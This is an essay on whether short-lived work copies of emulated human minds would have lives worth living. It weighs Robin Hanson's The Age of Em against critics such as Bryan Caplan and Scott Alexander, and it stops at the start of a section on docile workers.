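# The welfare of work copies of emulated minds

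## What a work copy is and what makes a life worth living

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind as software. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and rebuild it as a computer model. A good enough model would have that person's memories, temperament and skills, and would respond as they would have. Nobody has built such a model. Because software is easy to copy, an employer with access to one good emulated worker could run a thousand copies of her, give each a single task, and switch off nearly all of them when the tasks were done. A work copy like this might exist for an hour and spend almost all of it working. Could such a life be worth living?

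An *emulation* is a working software copy of a particular human brain, with that person's memories and character. A *work copy* is a copy of an emulation that someone makes to do a task and then ends or retires. The emulation it came from carries on, and is called the *original line*. To *end* a copy is to stop it for good without merging its memories back into the original line. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the fullest account of an economy built on such workers, the economist Robin Hanson calls emulations "ems" and work copies "spurs".

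### Emulation, copying and speed

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain by reproducing the brain's internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs, by whatever means. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

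In a talk on his book, Hanson lists three things engineers would need to emulate a brain: cheap, fast, highly parallel computers; scans that show each brain cell's type and connections; and models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. They would not need a theory of thought. A programmer can move an old program to a new machine without understanding the program, by making the new machine imitate the old one, and Hanson expects brains to move to computers in the same way.

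This is still a long way off. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals such as the fruit fly, and the largest piece of human brain mapped at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. After a burst of online demonstrations with virtual flies, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded even a fly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the nearest thing to a human-scale run, a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons at Fudan University that relied on guessed wiring and ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed.

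If emulation works, a new copy begins with exactly the memories and habits of the emulation it came from, and the two diverge from that moment. Hanson assumes that people can do little with the file except start, stop, copy or erase it and change its speed. His book also allows minor tweaks, but no real redesign. This assumption matters for welfare because it makes the worker psychologically human, with boredom and a need for rest that an employer can't simply delete.

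Speed is the other novelty. *Clock time* is time as an outside clock measures it. *Subjective time* measures how much mental processing the emulation goes through, in units of normal human processing. An emulation's *speed* is subjective time divided by clock time:

$$\text{speed} = \frac{\text{subjective time}}{\text{clock time}}$$

At speed 1,000, which Hanson guesses would be typical, a one-hour task takes 3.6 seconds on the clock and a subjective year goes by in under nine hours. He also expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, over a range of at least a million times faster or slower than a human. An hour of subjective time therefore costs about the same at any speed. (Philosophers dispute whether a fast worker's hour should also count for as much as a slow one's. At speed 1 the question doesn't arise, and the examples below all assume speed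 1.)

### The working day in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book, which he revised in 2018, uses standard economics to forecast what would happen in competitive, lightly regulated markets. If a worker earns much more than it costs to run her, somebody can profit by running another copy of her, and the extra copies push the wage down. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. His forecast requires that about 1,000 scanned humans compete for the jobs and that engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. He concedes that strong global limits on copying could prevent the fall, though enforcing them would take heavy surveillance.

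An emulation in this kind of poverty can still have a beautiful virtual house, which costs almost nothing, and need never go hungry or fall ill. But it struggles to afford free time, because an hour on a virtual beach uses as much hardware as an hour at a desk and earns nothing.

Hanson pictures emulations as workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. An original that keeps those hours has to pay for 24 hours of hardware with 12 hours of wages, so it must earn at least twice its running cost for every hour it works. A work copy can earn less because it starts rested and stops before it needs to sleep, so nearly every hour of hardware it uses is an hour of work. In Hanson's book, an emulation makes such copies at the start of the workday, and each retires or ends by the close of the day. Many of their tasks take about one subjective hour. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor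 of two or three, which an employer must weigh against losing whatever the copy would have learned from the job. He expects work copies to do most of the work in the economy.

The length of an hour comes from a passage on fatigue, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so one minute of rest repairs ten minutes of work. The arithmetic for an hour goes like this:

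- 60 minutes of work × 0.1% = a 6% loss of performance
- 6% ÷ 1% per minute = 6 minutes of rest

A six-minute break after every hour of work takes up about 9% of the time, which the book rounds to a tenth of the workday. Two hours without a break would lower productivity by 12% and require a 12-minute break to recover, and Hanson thinks workers should not go much longer than that between breaks. If the breaks come out of the 12-hour day, a worker rests for about 65 minutes and works for a little under 11 hours. Running hardware for 24 hours to get 11 hours of work gives a ratio of about 2.2, which fits the low end of the saving Hanson claims for work copies.

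The book cites Trougakos and Hideg (2009) and Alvanchi and colleagues (2012) for the passage, but a single pair of rates for all mental work must be a simplification. The decline also can't stay linear for long, because performance would reach zero after about 17 hours. More importantly for welfare, the rates measure only output. A worker who is 6% less productive after an hour may feel fine or wretched.

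An hour-long copy starts at full performance, finishes at 94% and averages 97%. It then needs six minutes of rest, which it never takes if its employer ends it on the hour. Every copy still benefits from the rest that the original line took beforehand. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps one full night and whose employer then makes a new copy of her in that rested state for each round of operations.

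Hanson describes a similar case, an emulated plumber. Every day a thousand copies of the plumber each do a two-hour job, and only one of them continues to the next day. That one remembers twenty years of two-hour workdays, "a life of leisure". Yet Hanson estimates that over 99% of the copies' combined time is spent working. This is right if the survivor's sleep is left out, since the copies do 2,000 hours of plumbing a day and the survivor has 14 waking hours off. So a work copy can remember a restful life while having almost no rest of its own.

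### The assumption that emulations are conscious

None of this matters to the plumber unless the plumber is conscious. Hanson calls the question of consciousness fascinating but deliberately ignores it, because his forecast only requires emulations to behave like people. To judge their welfare, we also need to consider whether they are conscious.

The economist Bryan Caplan, a persistent critic of Hanson on this point, denies that emulations would be conscious. He argued on Econlib (2016) that diaries, films and chess programs all express thoughts and feelings without having any, so a machine's acting as if it feels is poor evidence that it does. If it feels nothing, it has no welfare to consider, and sacrificing human welfare for its sake would be a mistake.

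The argument works well against the language model with the diary. It is weaker against an emulation, which by definition copies the causes of behaviour in the brain as well as the behaviour. To rule out a conscious emulation, Caplan needs the stronger claim that thoughts and feelings require the biological material itself. He makes that claim in another Econlib post, where he says that expecting a simulated brain to be conscious is like expecting it to put out a fire when someone pours it over the flames. One of his readers, Tom Davies, gave the usual reply by asking when a person would expect to lose consciousness if surgeons replaced their neurons with emulated ones, one at a time. Caplan's view implies that the person would lose consciousness at some point, or at least gradually, even though they would go on reporting that nothing had changed. Many people find that hard to believe, but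 their disbelief doesn't refute his view.

If Caplan is right, a work copy has no welfare, good or bad. What follows assumes instead that emulations are conscious and that a given hour of work feels to them roughly as it would to the human they came from.

### Three theories of what is good for a worker

A *life worth living* contains more good than bad for the one who lives it. Philosophers have long disagreed about which things count as good, and they usually sort the answers into three families. A work copy of the plumber, for example, might live for two hours and spend them repairing a burst pipe.

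Hedonism holds that a life goes better the more pleasant experience and the less unpleasant experience it contains, and that nothing else matters. To judge the plumber's two hours, a hedonist would ask whether the plumber was absorbed in the repair, bored, or anxious about the deadline, and whether dread of the ending spoiled the last ten minutes. On this view, whether the pipe held afterwards is irrelevant to how well the plumber's life went.

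Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On this view, fixing the pipe makes the plumber's life go better if the plumber wanted to fix it. But a work copy also inherits the desires that the original had before the copy was made. It wants to see its husband tonight and to finish the novel it began last week. The original line will do both, but it is unclear whether that satisfies the copy's desires or only those of the original line. The answer depends largely on whether the copy wants its husband to have company tonight or wants to be there itself.

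Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure and whether or not the person wants them. The lists vary, but common entries are knowledge, achievement, friendship and some control over one's own life. The plumber's two hours include a small achievement and perhaps some good company on the job, but very little control and no friendship that begins and deepens in that time. An objective-list theorist might rate the life poorly even though the plumber enjoyed every minute and wanted nothing else.

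### Adding up a life

The simplest way to put a value on a life is to add up its moments. Let *w(t)* be *momentary welfare*, which is how good or bad moment *t* is for the one living it, with good moments above zero and bad ones below. For a life that runs from time 0 to time *T*, the value is

$$V = \int_0^T w(t)\,dt$$

The life is worth living if *V* is greater than zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a work copy starts its hour fresh, at +2, and that its momentary welfare declines steadily to −1 by the end. It crosses zero after 40 minutes. Those 40 minutes contribute +40 and the last 20 contribute −10, for a total of +30. On this formula, a worker can end the hour miserable and still have had a life worth living. Six minutes of pleasant rest at +1 afterwards would have added another 6, which is one measure of what the copy loses when its employer ends it on the hour.

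The formula suits hedonism, which holds that only feelings matter, because feelings happen at particular times. It fits desire theories badly. A desire can be fulfilled after the person who had it is gone, or without their knowing, and it is hard to say which minute of their life was better for it. People also have desires about their lives as a whole. Objective-list theories have a related difficulty, because dividing an achievement or a friendship into minutes does not preserve its value. Some philosophers add that a life that improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse, and the copy in the example has its moments in the worse order.

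Whether a life is worth living also depends on where zero is on the welfare scale. The *neutral level* is the level of welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. It is different from the subsistence wage, which is the income needed to keep the hardware running, however life on that hardware feels. One rough test for a single moment is to ask whether the worker would skip it if skipping changed nothing else. People are not very good at judging this. Many would skip a long flight that was dull but not unpleasant. A small mistake about zero can reverse the verdict. If the true zero in the example is 0.6 higher on the scale, the copy's hour drops from +30 to −6.

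### Three separate questions

A life is worth living if its welfare is above the neutral level. Hanson's favourable verdict relies on this comparison, since he appeals to how many creatures would find their lives worth living.

Whether a work copy's life is as good as an ordinary human life today depends on whether we compare whole lives or hours. A copy that lives for an hour has, almost by definition, less total good in its life than a person who lives for eighty years. But hour for hour, its life might be better than those of many people with jobs, particularly if the employer copies someone who loves the work and does it on a morning when that person feels good.

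Whether it was right to create the worker depends only partly on the worker's welfare. It also depends on why someone made the copy, whether the original line agreed to it, and whether the copy could have had a longer or easier life for a little more money. A person could accept that the plumber's two hours were pleasant and well worth having, and still think that nobody should make a person to fix a pipe.

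## The view that these lives would be good

Hanson thinks that most emulations would have lives worth living, and he has been making versions of the case since 1994. Put together from an essay, some blog posts and his book, it comes to four claims:

1. Emulations on near-subsistence wages would be short of free time and status, but they would not be hungry, ill or in pain.
2. Employers would mostly copy people who are very productive and willing to work very hard.
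3. People like that tend to be happy, or at least to find life worth living, even though they work most of the time.
4. A copy has the temperament of the person it came from, so it would feel much the same way about a life of work.

On this argument, even an employer who cares only about output would choose workers who like working, and those workers would fare well as a result. But any of these claims could be false even if the others are true, and some have much less evidence than others.

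### The lawyer who agrees to a copy

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is told that somebody else will pay to make a copy of her. She doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. She would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson suggests she might agree if she decided that the copy would consider its life "worth living", meaning better to have existed than not. Since the copy could earn a lawyer's wages, she might agree even if it started life in debt for its hardware.

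Many lawyers would refuse to be copied, but those who accepted would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest level at which they still thought a copy's life was worth having. Hanson admits that few productive people today would work for subsistence wages, but he thinks most of the population would soon descend from those few, people "who value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by lending to capable candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay. He also expects emulations to give up "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't add enough to their long-run productivity.

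Each copy would be poorer as a result, but Hanson argues that this would not be bad from the copies' own point of view. They would prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. (A copy is better placed than a child here, since at the moment of copying it has the same preferences as whoever made the choice.)

All of this concerns what people would agree to. If welfare consists in getting what you want, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the copies' lives would go well. It is weaker evidence for a hedonist, because a person can want to exist without enjoying it much, and the lending and copying that Hanson describes would favour minds that want to exist, whether or not they enjoy it.

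There is also a problem like the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a copy of any of ten lawyers would have a life worth −1 at the going wage, but the lawyers can only guess at this value. Nine guess a number below zero and refuse. The tenth guesses +2 and agrees. All the copies then come from the most over-optimistic lawyer, and they begin life sharing her opinion. An investor who profits from her optimism has little reason to correct it. Hanson's later scenario partly remedies this, because emulations could watch older copies of themselves doing the same jobs, which would give the tenth lawyer better evidence.

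In the book's chapter on evaluation, Hanson argues that people usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral the residents are, and that the emulation world does well on both counts. He thinks it also does well when judged by how many creatures find their lives worth living, "as productive people are happier". His website for the book has the line "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." He was still presenting the scenario in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

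### What poverty would mean for an emulation

Hanson thinks the word "subsistence" misleads people here because it suggests hunger, disease and cold. His main passage on quality of life, which Econlib quotes, largely lists what a poor emulation would escape, including hunger, sickness, exhaustion, pain, grime, hard labour and sudden unexpected death. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, because machines would do the dull parts. Emulations could have very good entertainment in their free time and a comfortable, indefinite retirement once they could no longer compete. Poverty would also hurt their status less than it does in a society where most people are rich, because nearly everyone would be poor.

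Most of this is plausible for software. Caplan's suspicion that employers would inflict pain on purpose is a separate matter. Reviewing the book on his blog, Peter McCluskey (2016) asked whether the workers' wages would be 50% above subsistence or only 1% above it. He thought that Hanson had hinted at 50%, and that the difference was important but would be lost in short summaries of the book. A commenter who was evidently Hanson replied below the review that he should have been clearer, and guessed that 10% would be typical, with variation between individuals.

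The difference is easy to put into hours. Take subsistence to be the wage at which an emulation has to work 12 hours to pay for 24 hours of hardware. If it earned more than that and spent the extra on time off, its day would change like this:

| Wage above subsistence | Work needed per day | Extra free time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 h 53 min | 7 min |
| 10% | 10 h 55 min | 65 min |
| 50% | 8 h | 4 h |

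At 50%, an emulation has an ordinary working day by the standards of rich countries today. At 10%, if it sleeps for eight hours, it has about five hours a day to itself, which is a short evening. It might not take that time off, though, because Hanson's essay implies that selection would favour emulations that spent spare money on new copies or new skills and took leisure only when it was profitable. McCluskey was less worried than one might expect from these numbers. He thought emulations could just as well be described as rich people with high living expenses, and that most would be too comfortable to be obvious objects of charity.

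However, only the original line gets an evening of leisure. A copy that lasts an hour gets no entertainment, and no retirement either if its employer ends it. From Hanson's list, it keeps only freedom from hunger, sickness and pain, and a job that is at least somewhat interesting. That may be enough for a good hour, but the copy's welfare depends almost entirely on how the work feels.

### Who would get copied

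Hanson expects competition to select extraordinary people. Most wages would go to copies of about a thousand humans, and he compares the typical emulation with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He predicts from what is known about productive workers that emulations would tend to be married, religious, smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable, not neurotic, and early risers. Most would also be mentally 50 or older, because he expects productivity to peak at about that age. He notes that people grow more composed and less neurotic as they age.

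The argument from personality is probably the strongest part of the case. Extraverted people who aren't neurotic tend to report happier lives, and a copy would have exactly the same traits as the original. An employer who made ten thousand copies of a calm, cheerful 50-year-old would have a calm, cheerful workforce, at least at first.

Marriage is also on the list, but it doesn't copy in the same way. The copy of a happily married engineer remembers the marriage, while the spouse stays with the original. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, so friendships at work could survive copying better than families would.

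The same problem affects the claim that productive people are happier. If their temperament makes them both happy and productive, the happiness should carry over to the copies. If they are happy because productive people today get money, admiration and control over their time, much of it might not. Hanson writes in *Caplan on Age of Em*, his reply to Caplan's review, that the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people in the world today. He was arguing that nobody gets good work out of such people by threatening them with pain. The analogy is weaker evidence about welfare, because those people are also mostly rich and famous, and can take long breaks from work.

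### What workaholics show

In a blog post written before the book, Hanson asked whether the lives of workaholics are worth at least roughly a tenth as much as typical human lives. He considered this a key issue in judging whether the arrival of emulations would be glorious or horrifying. He had known quite a few workaholics, many of them engineers, and judged their lives "no less than half as worth living" as average ones, and often far more. They spend less time on stories, idle conversation and play, but he found them recognisably human, with qualities he respected.

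The figure of one half seems to rest only on an economist's impression of the workaholics he knows. He will mostly think of people who are still working, because the ones who burned out are less likely to come to mind. He also sees workaholics from the outside, and often at work, where they are presumably at their best. He can respect their qualities without knowing how good their lives are for them.

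"Half as worth living" also leaves little room for error about the neutral level. If an average life scores +10 and a workaholic's +5, raising that level by 6 points leaves the average life worth living, at +4, but drops the workaholic's to −1. One reader fairly pointed out in Hanson's defense that he was offering a lower bound, not a best guess. But a lower bound needs better evidence, since it has to hold for the unhappy cases too.

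A harder problem is that workaholics also have lives outside work. Someone who works 70 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has 42 hours left, or six hours a day, for meals, family and everything else. Workaholics can usually quit, and they may enjoy work partly because of what it gets them outside the office. A copy that runs for an hour has the work and none of the rest, and nobody has observed a human life like that.

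Hanson has tried to remove some of these extras. In another post, he imagines that Jiro Ono, the celebrated Tokyo sushi chef, gives his sushi away and has enough food, warmth and health but few luxuries. Since Jiro spends most of his time at work, Hanson thinks being poor would probably make little difference to his quality of life. He may well be right, but this poor Jiro is still the best in the world at what he does, still has his regular customers, and can close early if he feels like it. Taking away his money tests only one of the things that might make his life good, and probably not the most important one.

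Copying would affect a worker's standing. A reader of the workaholics post asked whether people who work hard to raise their status would still do so among billions of their own copies. The reader suggested that employers might do better to copy someone who enjoys work less but can cope with being "nothing special". Hanson's answer about poverty, that it hurts less when everyone shares it, might also apply to lost status. If it doesn't, employers would have a reason to avoid copying the people whose love of work made the argument attractive.

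Other readers objected that some people work constantly to avoid distress. One of them thought that these lives were probably worth living anyway, but that it would be better to treat the problem and work less. An employer has no reason to treat the distress if it is what makes the worker keep working. On Hanson's assumptions, engineers couldn't easily edit it out either, so every copy of her would start its hour with the same distress. But Hanson expects the most productive workers to be unusually free of neuroticism, which should exclude many such people from being copied. Finding out how much hard work comes from enjoyment and how much from distress would require data on how people feel at work, not just the example of Hanson's acquaintances.

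### The comparison with the past

Hanson also appeals to history. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he tells readers alarmed by near-subsistence wages to remember that almost all animals have lived at that level, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and as a billion people still do. He calls this "by far the usual case". Caplan replied that no parent would find this comforting about their own child. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he had called the fact worth remembering because it might change how people think about low wages, and that he was not telling them to stop worrying.

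Hanson put more weight on this argument in an online exchange with a critic of the scenario. He said the critic seemed to think that typical human lives in history were not worth living, and so to prefer that those people had never existed. The critic said he would rather their lives had been better than that there had been more of them. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Hanson's challenge. If most subsistence farmers had lives worth living, a low income can't by itself put an emulation's life below the neutral level. Anyone who thinks it does has to explain why emulations are different or accept that most subsistence farmers' lives were not worth living.

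But we know little about how those farmers felt. Peasant farmers make up a majority of all humans who have ever lived, according to *Collections* (2025), a blog series on their lives, but they were rarely literate and left little evidence of their daily experience. People who are poor now can answer surveys, and Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that they don't share some outsiders' romantic view of life on very little. So the fact that a way of life is usual is poor evidence that it is fine. This doesn't show that poor people's lives fall below zero, and they face hunger and illness, which emulations wouldn't.

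Peasants and emulations can also both live near subsistence and still get very different amounts of rest. An earlier part of *Collections* explains that bare subsistence was not enough for peasants, but that they had little to gain from working for much more. Thieves or tax collectors could take their savings, and when a harvest failed there might be no food to buy at any price. A peasant who had done enough therefore had some reason to stop. An emulation has much less reason to stop, because it pays for its hardware even when idle.

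As a closer comparison, Hanson reports that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs between about 1820 and 1850. A 12-hour day comes to 72 hours over six days, which is inside that range, or 84 hours over seven, which is well above it. So if emulations got one day off a week, the original line's schedule would require hours that large populations have kept up for decades.

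Hanson used these figures to answer Caplan's suggestion that employers would copy only docile, robot-like people. He argued that the workers of 1830 submitted to long hours and were still human enough for us to understand by analogy with ourselves. The figures support this, but they don't show that the workers enjoyed the long hours. When wages later rose, working hours fell a lot, which suggests that many people had not valued the last few hours of their working week for their own sake, though they may still have been glad to be alive.

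### Worth living and "glorious"

Hanson concluded from his thoughts on workaholics that the arrival of emulations would be "more glorious than horrifying". One reader objected that lives merely worth living would make the future "moderately good" at best, and that a glorious one would need lives that are a great deal of fun. The reader has a point about the word "glorious", because Hanson's evidence, if it holds up, shows only that these lives would be worth living. A glorious future would require either much better lives or a great many of them. Hanson has said that adding trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway "sounds good to me", which suggests that he is relying partly on the number of lives.

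Caplan once asked Hanson to rate these futures from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Answering on Econlib (2016), Hanson gave a 2 to humans carrying on without any AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to reaching the emulation era. If biological humans went extinct a year into that era, he would take off only a tenth of a point. But he was scoring the whole future, including the better chance of continuing that he thinks emulations would bring, so the 5 is not a rating of an emulated worker's daily life. He also stressed that he had written the book as an expert on facts and not on values. In an earlier passage, quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group, he told readers who study the details and still want to disown such descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

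## The view that competition or coercion would make them bad

The favourable case assumes that employers who want good work will end up with workers who enjoy it. Two of Hanson's critics doubted this in 2016, for different reasons. Bryan Caplan thought owners could get the work through threats, so they wouldn't need to care whether the workers enjoyed it. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, thought competition would strip emulations of everything that didn't help them work, even if no owner was cruel. If Caplan is right, the copies would be miserable while they worked. It is less clear how they would feel in Alexander's scenario, where they might feel wonderful or nothing at all.

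### Caplan's argument from coercion

Hanson had described Caplan as claiming that all emulations would be slaves without human personalities. Caplan replied that he would say this only of "a large majority", and that they would have "little human personality". He gave his reasons in five steps:

1. Most people wouldn't see an emulation as human, and neither would the law. Sympathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other.
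2. At the start, humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, owners would simply follow their own interest.
3. Apart from those barriers, an owner has only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that he doesn't know how much each of them can do.
4. Copying removes that reason. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve, and threaten every later copy with horrible pain if it does less.
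5. Owners would keep this control. Kindness would cost more and more as the emulation economy grew, and workers chosen for docility wouldn't organise a rebellion.

The idea of testing copies is meant to explain why slave owners who could whip people often rewarded them as well. Caplan thinks they used rewards because they couldn't tell a lazy worker from a weak one. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of his workforce, while a lower quota lets the strongest workers coast.

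Copies of one person vary less in how much work they can do than ordinary workers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary clerks can process anything from 50 to 150 forms a day. If an employer punished everyone who missed a quota of 95, nearly half would be punished however hard they tried. But if forty frightened test copies of a single clerk all process between 95 and 105, almost any later copy can meet the same quota by working flat out.

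An owner in this position would rarely have to carry out the threat. That wouldn't help the workers much, because a copy that meets its quota avoids the pain but may spend the whole hour afraid. If fear holds its momentary welfare at −2 for all 60 minutes, the hour totals −120.

Threatening death is less effective against a copy that its owner will end in an hour anyway. The owner would have to threaten pain instead, but the copy could work out that hurting it after the job would use up hardware for no gain. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested a way around this. The owner could raise one emulation under very harsh punishment, copy it, and then only pretend that he would punish the copies. They would all remember that his earlier threats were real, and the cost of the upbringing would be divided among them.

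Caplan still doesn't think these lives would be bad, because he denies that emulations would be conscious. He calls his scenario "a great outcome", in which humans are rich and safe and the workers feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. One of his readers found it odd to use torture to motivate something that can't feel. Caplan can answer that an accurate copy would behave as if it feared pain, which is all the owner needs. But anyone who accepts his economics and rejects his view of consciousness should expect something close to the worst outcome in this debate.

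### Would owners treat emulations as things?

In a post, *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tried to state Caplan's position and concluded that it depended mostly on sympathy. Caplan agreed that sympathy between strangers has a huge influence on how people behave. He expects people to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters. As evidence he cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes flip as soon as people learn that someone is a machine. A reader pointed out that fiction is very weak evidence, and recalled a story in which the human character is racked with guilt after hurting a small robot that shrieks.

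Hanson thinks the first emulations would have some protection because the first scans would destroy the brain. He argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. In *The Future of Slavery*, he adds that they would be high earners who volunteered at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery.

He then concedes that if the law ever allowed slavery, copies of just one productive enslaved emulation could fill an entire slave sector, even if every other volunteer had refused. This weakens much of his preceding argument, because the workers' safety would depend on the law and on whether slavery was profitable.

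Hanson also points out, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that most people in history weren't slaves, even where competition was strong. This is true, but his explanation makes it weak evidence about emulations. He says slaves mostly came from wars and were valuable only if their captors could move them to where they were useful. For most of history, interest rates were too high for raising slave children to be a good investment. An owner of an emulation has none of these costs. The owner can make a trained adult in moments, and the emulation can't run away from the hardware.

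### Would slavery pay?

Alexander reports three of the book's reasons for expecting little slavery among emulations. Their wages would be so low that an owner would save very little by not paying them, the rule of law would be strong, and slaves would be less productive.

The size of the saving is easy to work out. Let *m* be the margin by which a free worker's wage exceeds the cost of running her, and suppose that what she produces is worth just what she is paid. An owner who pays no wage still has to pay for the hardware. If slavery lowers her output by a fraction *d*, then owning her is profitable only if

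$$(1-d)(1+m) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad d < \frac{m}{1+m}$$

If wages were 10% above running cost, slavery would become unprofitable once it cost the owner about 9% of the emulation's output. With wages 50% above running cost, the threshold would be 33%, and with wages 1% above, it would be about 1%. The same small margin would also have to cover guards and monitoring. A commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that if emulations earned only 0.1% above subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1% would use up the gain.

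This is a good answer to the worry that owners would enslave emulations to save on wages. It doesn't answer Caplan, who thinks threats would make workers produce more. If he is right, *d* is negative, and owning the worker is profitable however low wages are, provided the extra output covers the cost of control.

If pain raises output, freedom might not protect an emulation either. Another commenter on the same blog argued that competition would then favour free emulations who hire a service to hurt them when they slack. A commenter who was evidently Hanson replied that farming had lasted 10,000 years, with strong selection and slavery always possible, and that most wild animals aren't constantly in pain. The first commenter answered that wild animals do live under a constant threat of pain, and that software would make monitoring and punishment far cheaper than they were on a farm.

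In a comment under Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey wrote that a human owner who checks on his workers once a day would see an ordinary emulation only once every three or four of its years. (At 1,000 times human speed, the gap would be 2.7 years.) That is about as often as the owners of a sailing ship heard from the crew on the longest voyages. The top managers might work for millennia between checks. McCluskey thought that a company under close human control would be too static to compete with one whose managers could use their own judgement, and that emulated managers would feel empathy for their staff, as human managers do.

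The difference in speed rules out a human overseer, but not an emulated one who runs as fast as the workers. Caplan believes slave owners picked overseers for their lack of sympathy, and an owner of emulations would need to find only one such person to copy.

McCluskey also objected that test copies reveal a worker's true ability only if the tasks are fairly uniform over long periods. This limit protects an engineer on a five-year project much better than it protects a work copy, because an hour-long task that comes up thousands of times is the easiest kind to set a quota for. If an owner checked a single slot of hardware running at speed 1,000 once a day, 24,000 hour-long lives would begin and end between checks, and he could judge all of them from a table of output.

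### What the history of slavery supports

Caplan and Hanson agree that pain can force people to work, but they disagree about which kinds of work. Caplan's main example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they didn't deliver a bomb soon enough. Hanson argues in his book that pain can't be much use in advanced jobs because employers now use it so rarely. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers tried it. He is right about this gap in the evidence, since research on people who can quit doesn't show how they would work if they couldn't.

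The Soviet bomb is a poor test. American physicists had built one four years earlier without fearing execution, and the Soviet team had stolen details of the American design. Caplan accepts that Soviet and Nazi slaves usually produced little, but he says this is because the camps were meant to crush enemies, not maximise output. He may be right, but he still has only one favourable case.

The better evidence comes from societies where slaves did many kinds of work. Hanson describes several ways of dividing control over a person's pain, actions and income. Under what he calls full control, owners controlled all three and often used pain to force particular actions, as with galley rowers, silver miners and cotton pickers. Under mixed control, slaves kept some discretion and could earn some income or status, and owners seldom hurt them. This was more common in households, in complex jobs, and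 wherever a slave could easily escape or sabotage the work. Other slaves owed their owner a debt or a share of their earnings but otherwise mostly chose their own jobs.

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, offers an economic model of this pattern that compares supervision and pain with ordinary rewards, in jobs that depend mainly on effort and in jobs that depend mainly on care. Fear can make someone row harder, but in a delicate job a frightened or resentful worker can do a lot of damage before an overseer notices. Fenoaltea found that the model fits how owners governed and freed slaves in mines, farms, industry and services, in antiquity and in the Americas. This is probably the best support for Hanson's view that complex work would give emulations some protection.

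Historians dispute how much pain raised output, even for simple work. The historian Edward Baptist argues that systematic torture caused a large rise in how much cotton slaves picked in the American South. The economists Olmstead and Rhode attribute a fourfold rise, from 25 pounds to 100, to new varieties of cotton. Pseudoerasmus (2015), in *The Baptist Question Redux*, complains that Baptist mostly ignored their statistics, and warns that data from after emancipation can't settle the dispute.

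The economist Chris Blattman (2014) thinks that whipped people work harder when the entire system is against them, and points to an unpublished graph from one American plantation. But he notes that adults tend to escape violent masters. Slavery and serfdom therefore worked best where masters controlled the law or could hunt down runaways, and wages rose where force became harder to use, as on coffee farms in nineteenth-century Puerto Rico. In his research on child soldiers, commanders were more likely to reward those who could run away. This evidence is bad for emulations. If masters offered rewards partly because they feared escape, an owner whose workers can't escape has less reason to offer them.

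In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) argued that Hanson's summary of this history, which Hanson himself had called quick, was too quick. Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the US South. Hansen's figures range from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina, and Bourne, in a survey of American slavery, gives a third for the South as a whole by 1790. Hanson replied that he had meant the entire United States. Either way, a commercial society relied on slave labour across a large region for generations, so slavery looks less marginal than Hanson's summary suggested.

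Hansen also challenged the claim that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave children. When African American interviewers questioned former slaves, as many as 10% reported a white father. This matters for emulations because Hanson asks what treatment would be efficient, but an owner with total control over someone can also hurt them for reasons that have little to do with output.

Hanson and Hansen's disagreement about credit helps Caplan a little. Hanson wondered why Southern owners hadn't let slaves buy themselves out with debt. He suggested that credit markets had failed or, more plausibly, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen answered that the South had well-developed markets for financing slave purchases. Those markets served buyers, not slaves, so they don't settle the question, but they make a general lack of credit a less likely explanation. Econlib's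 account of the research adds that slavery was profitable for the average owner. But an owner can profit by keeping what he would have had to pay a free worker, even if pain doesn't raise output. With wages near subsistence, owners of emulations would make much less profit this way.

### Docile workers

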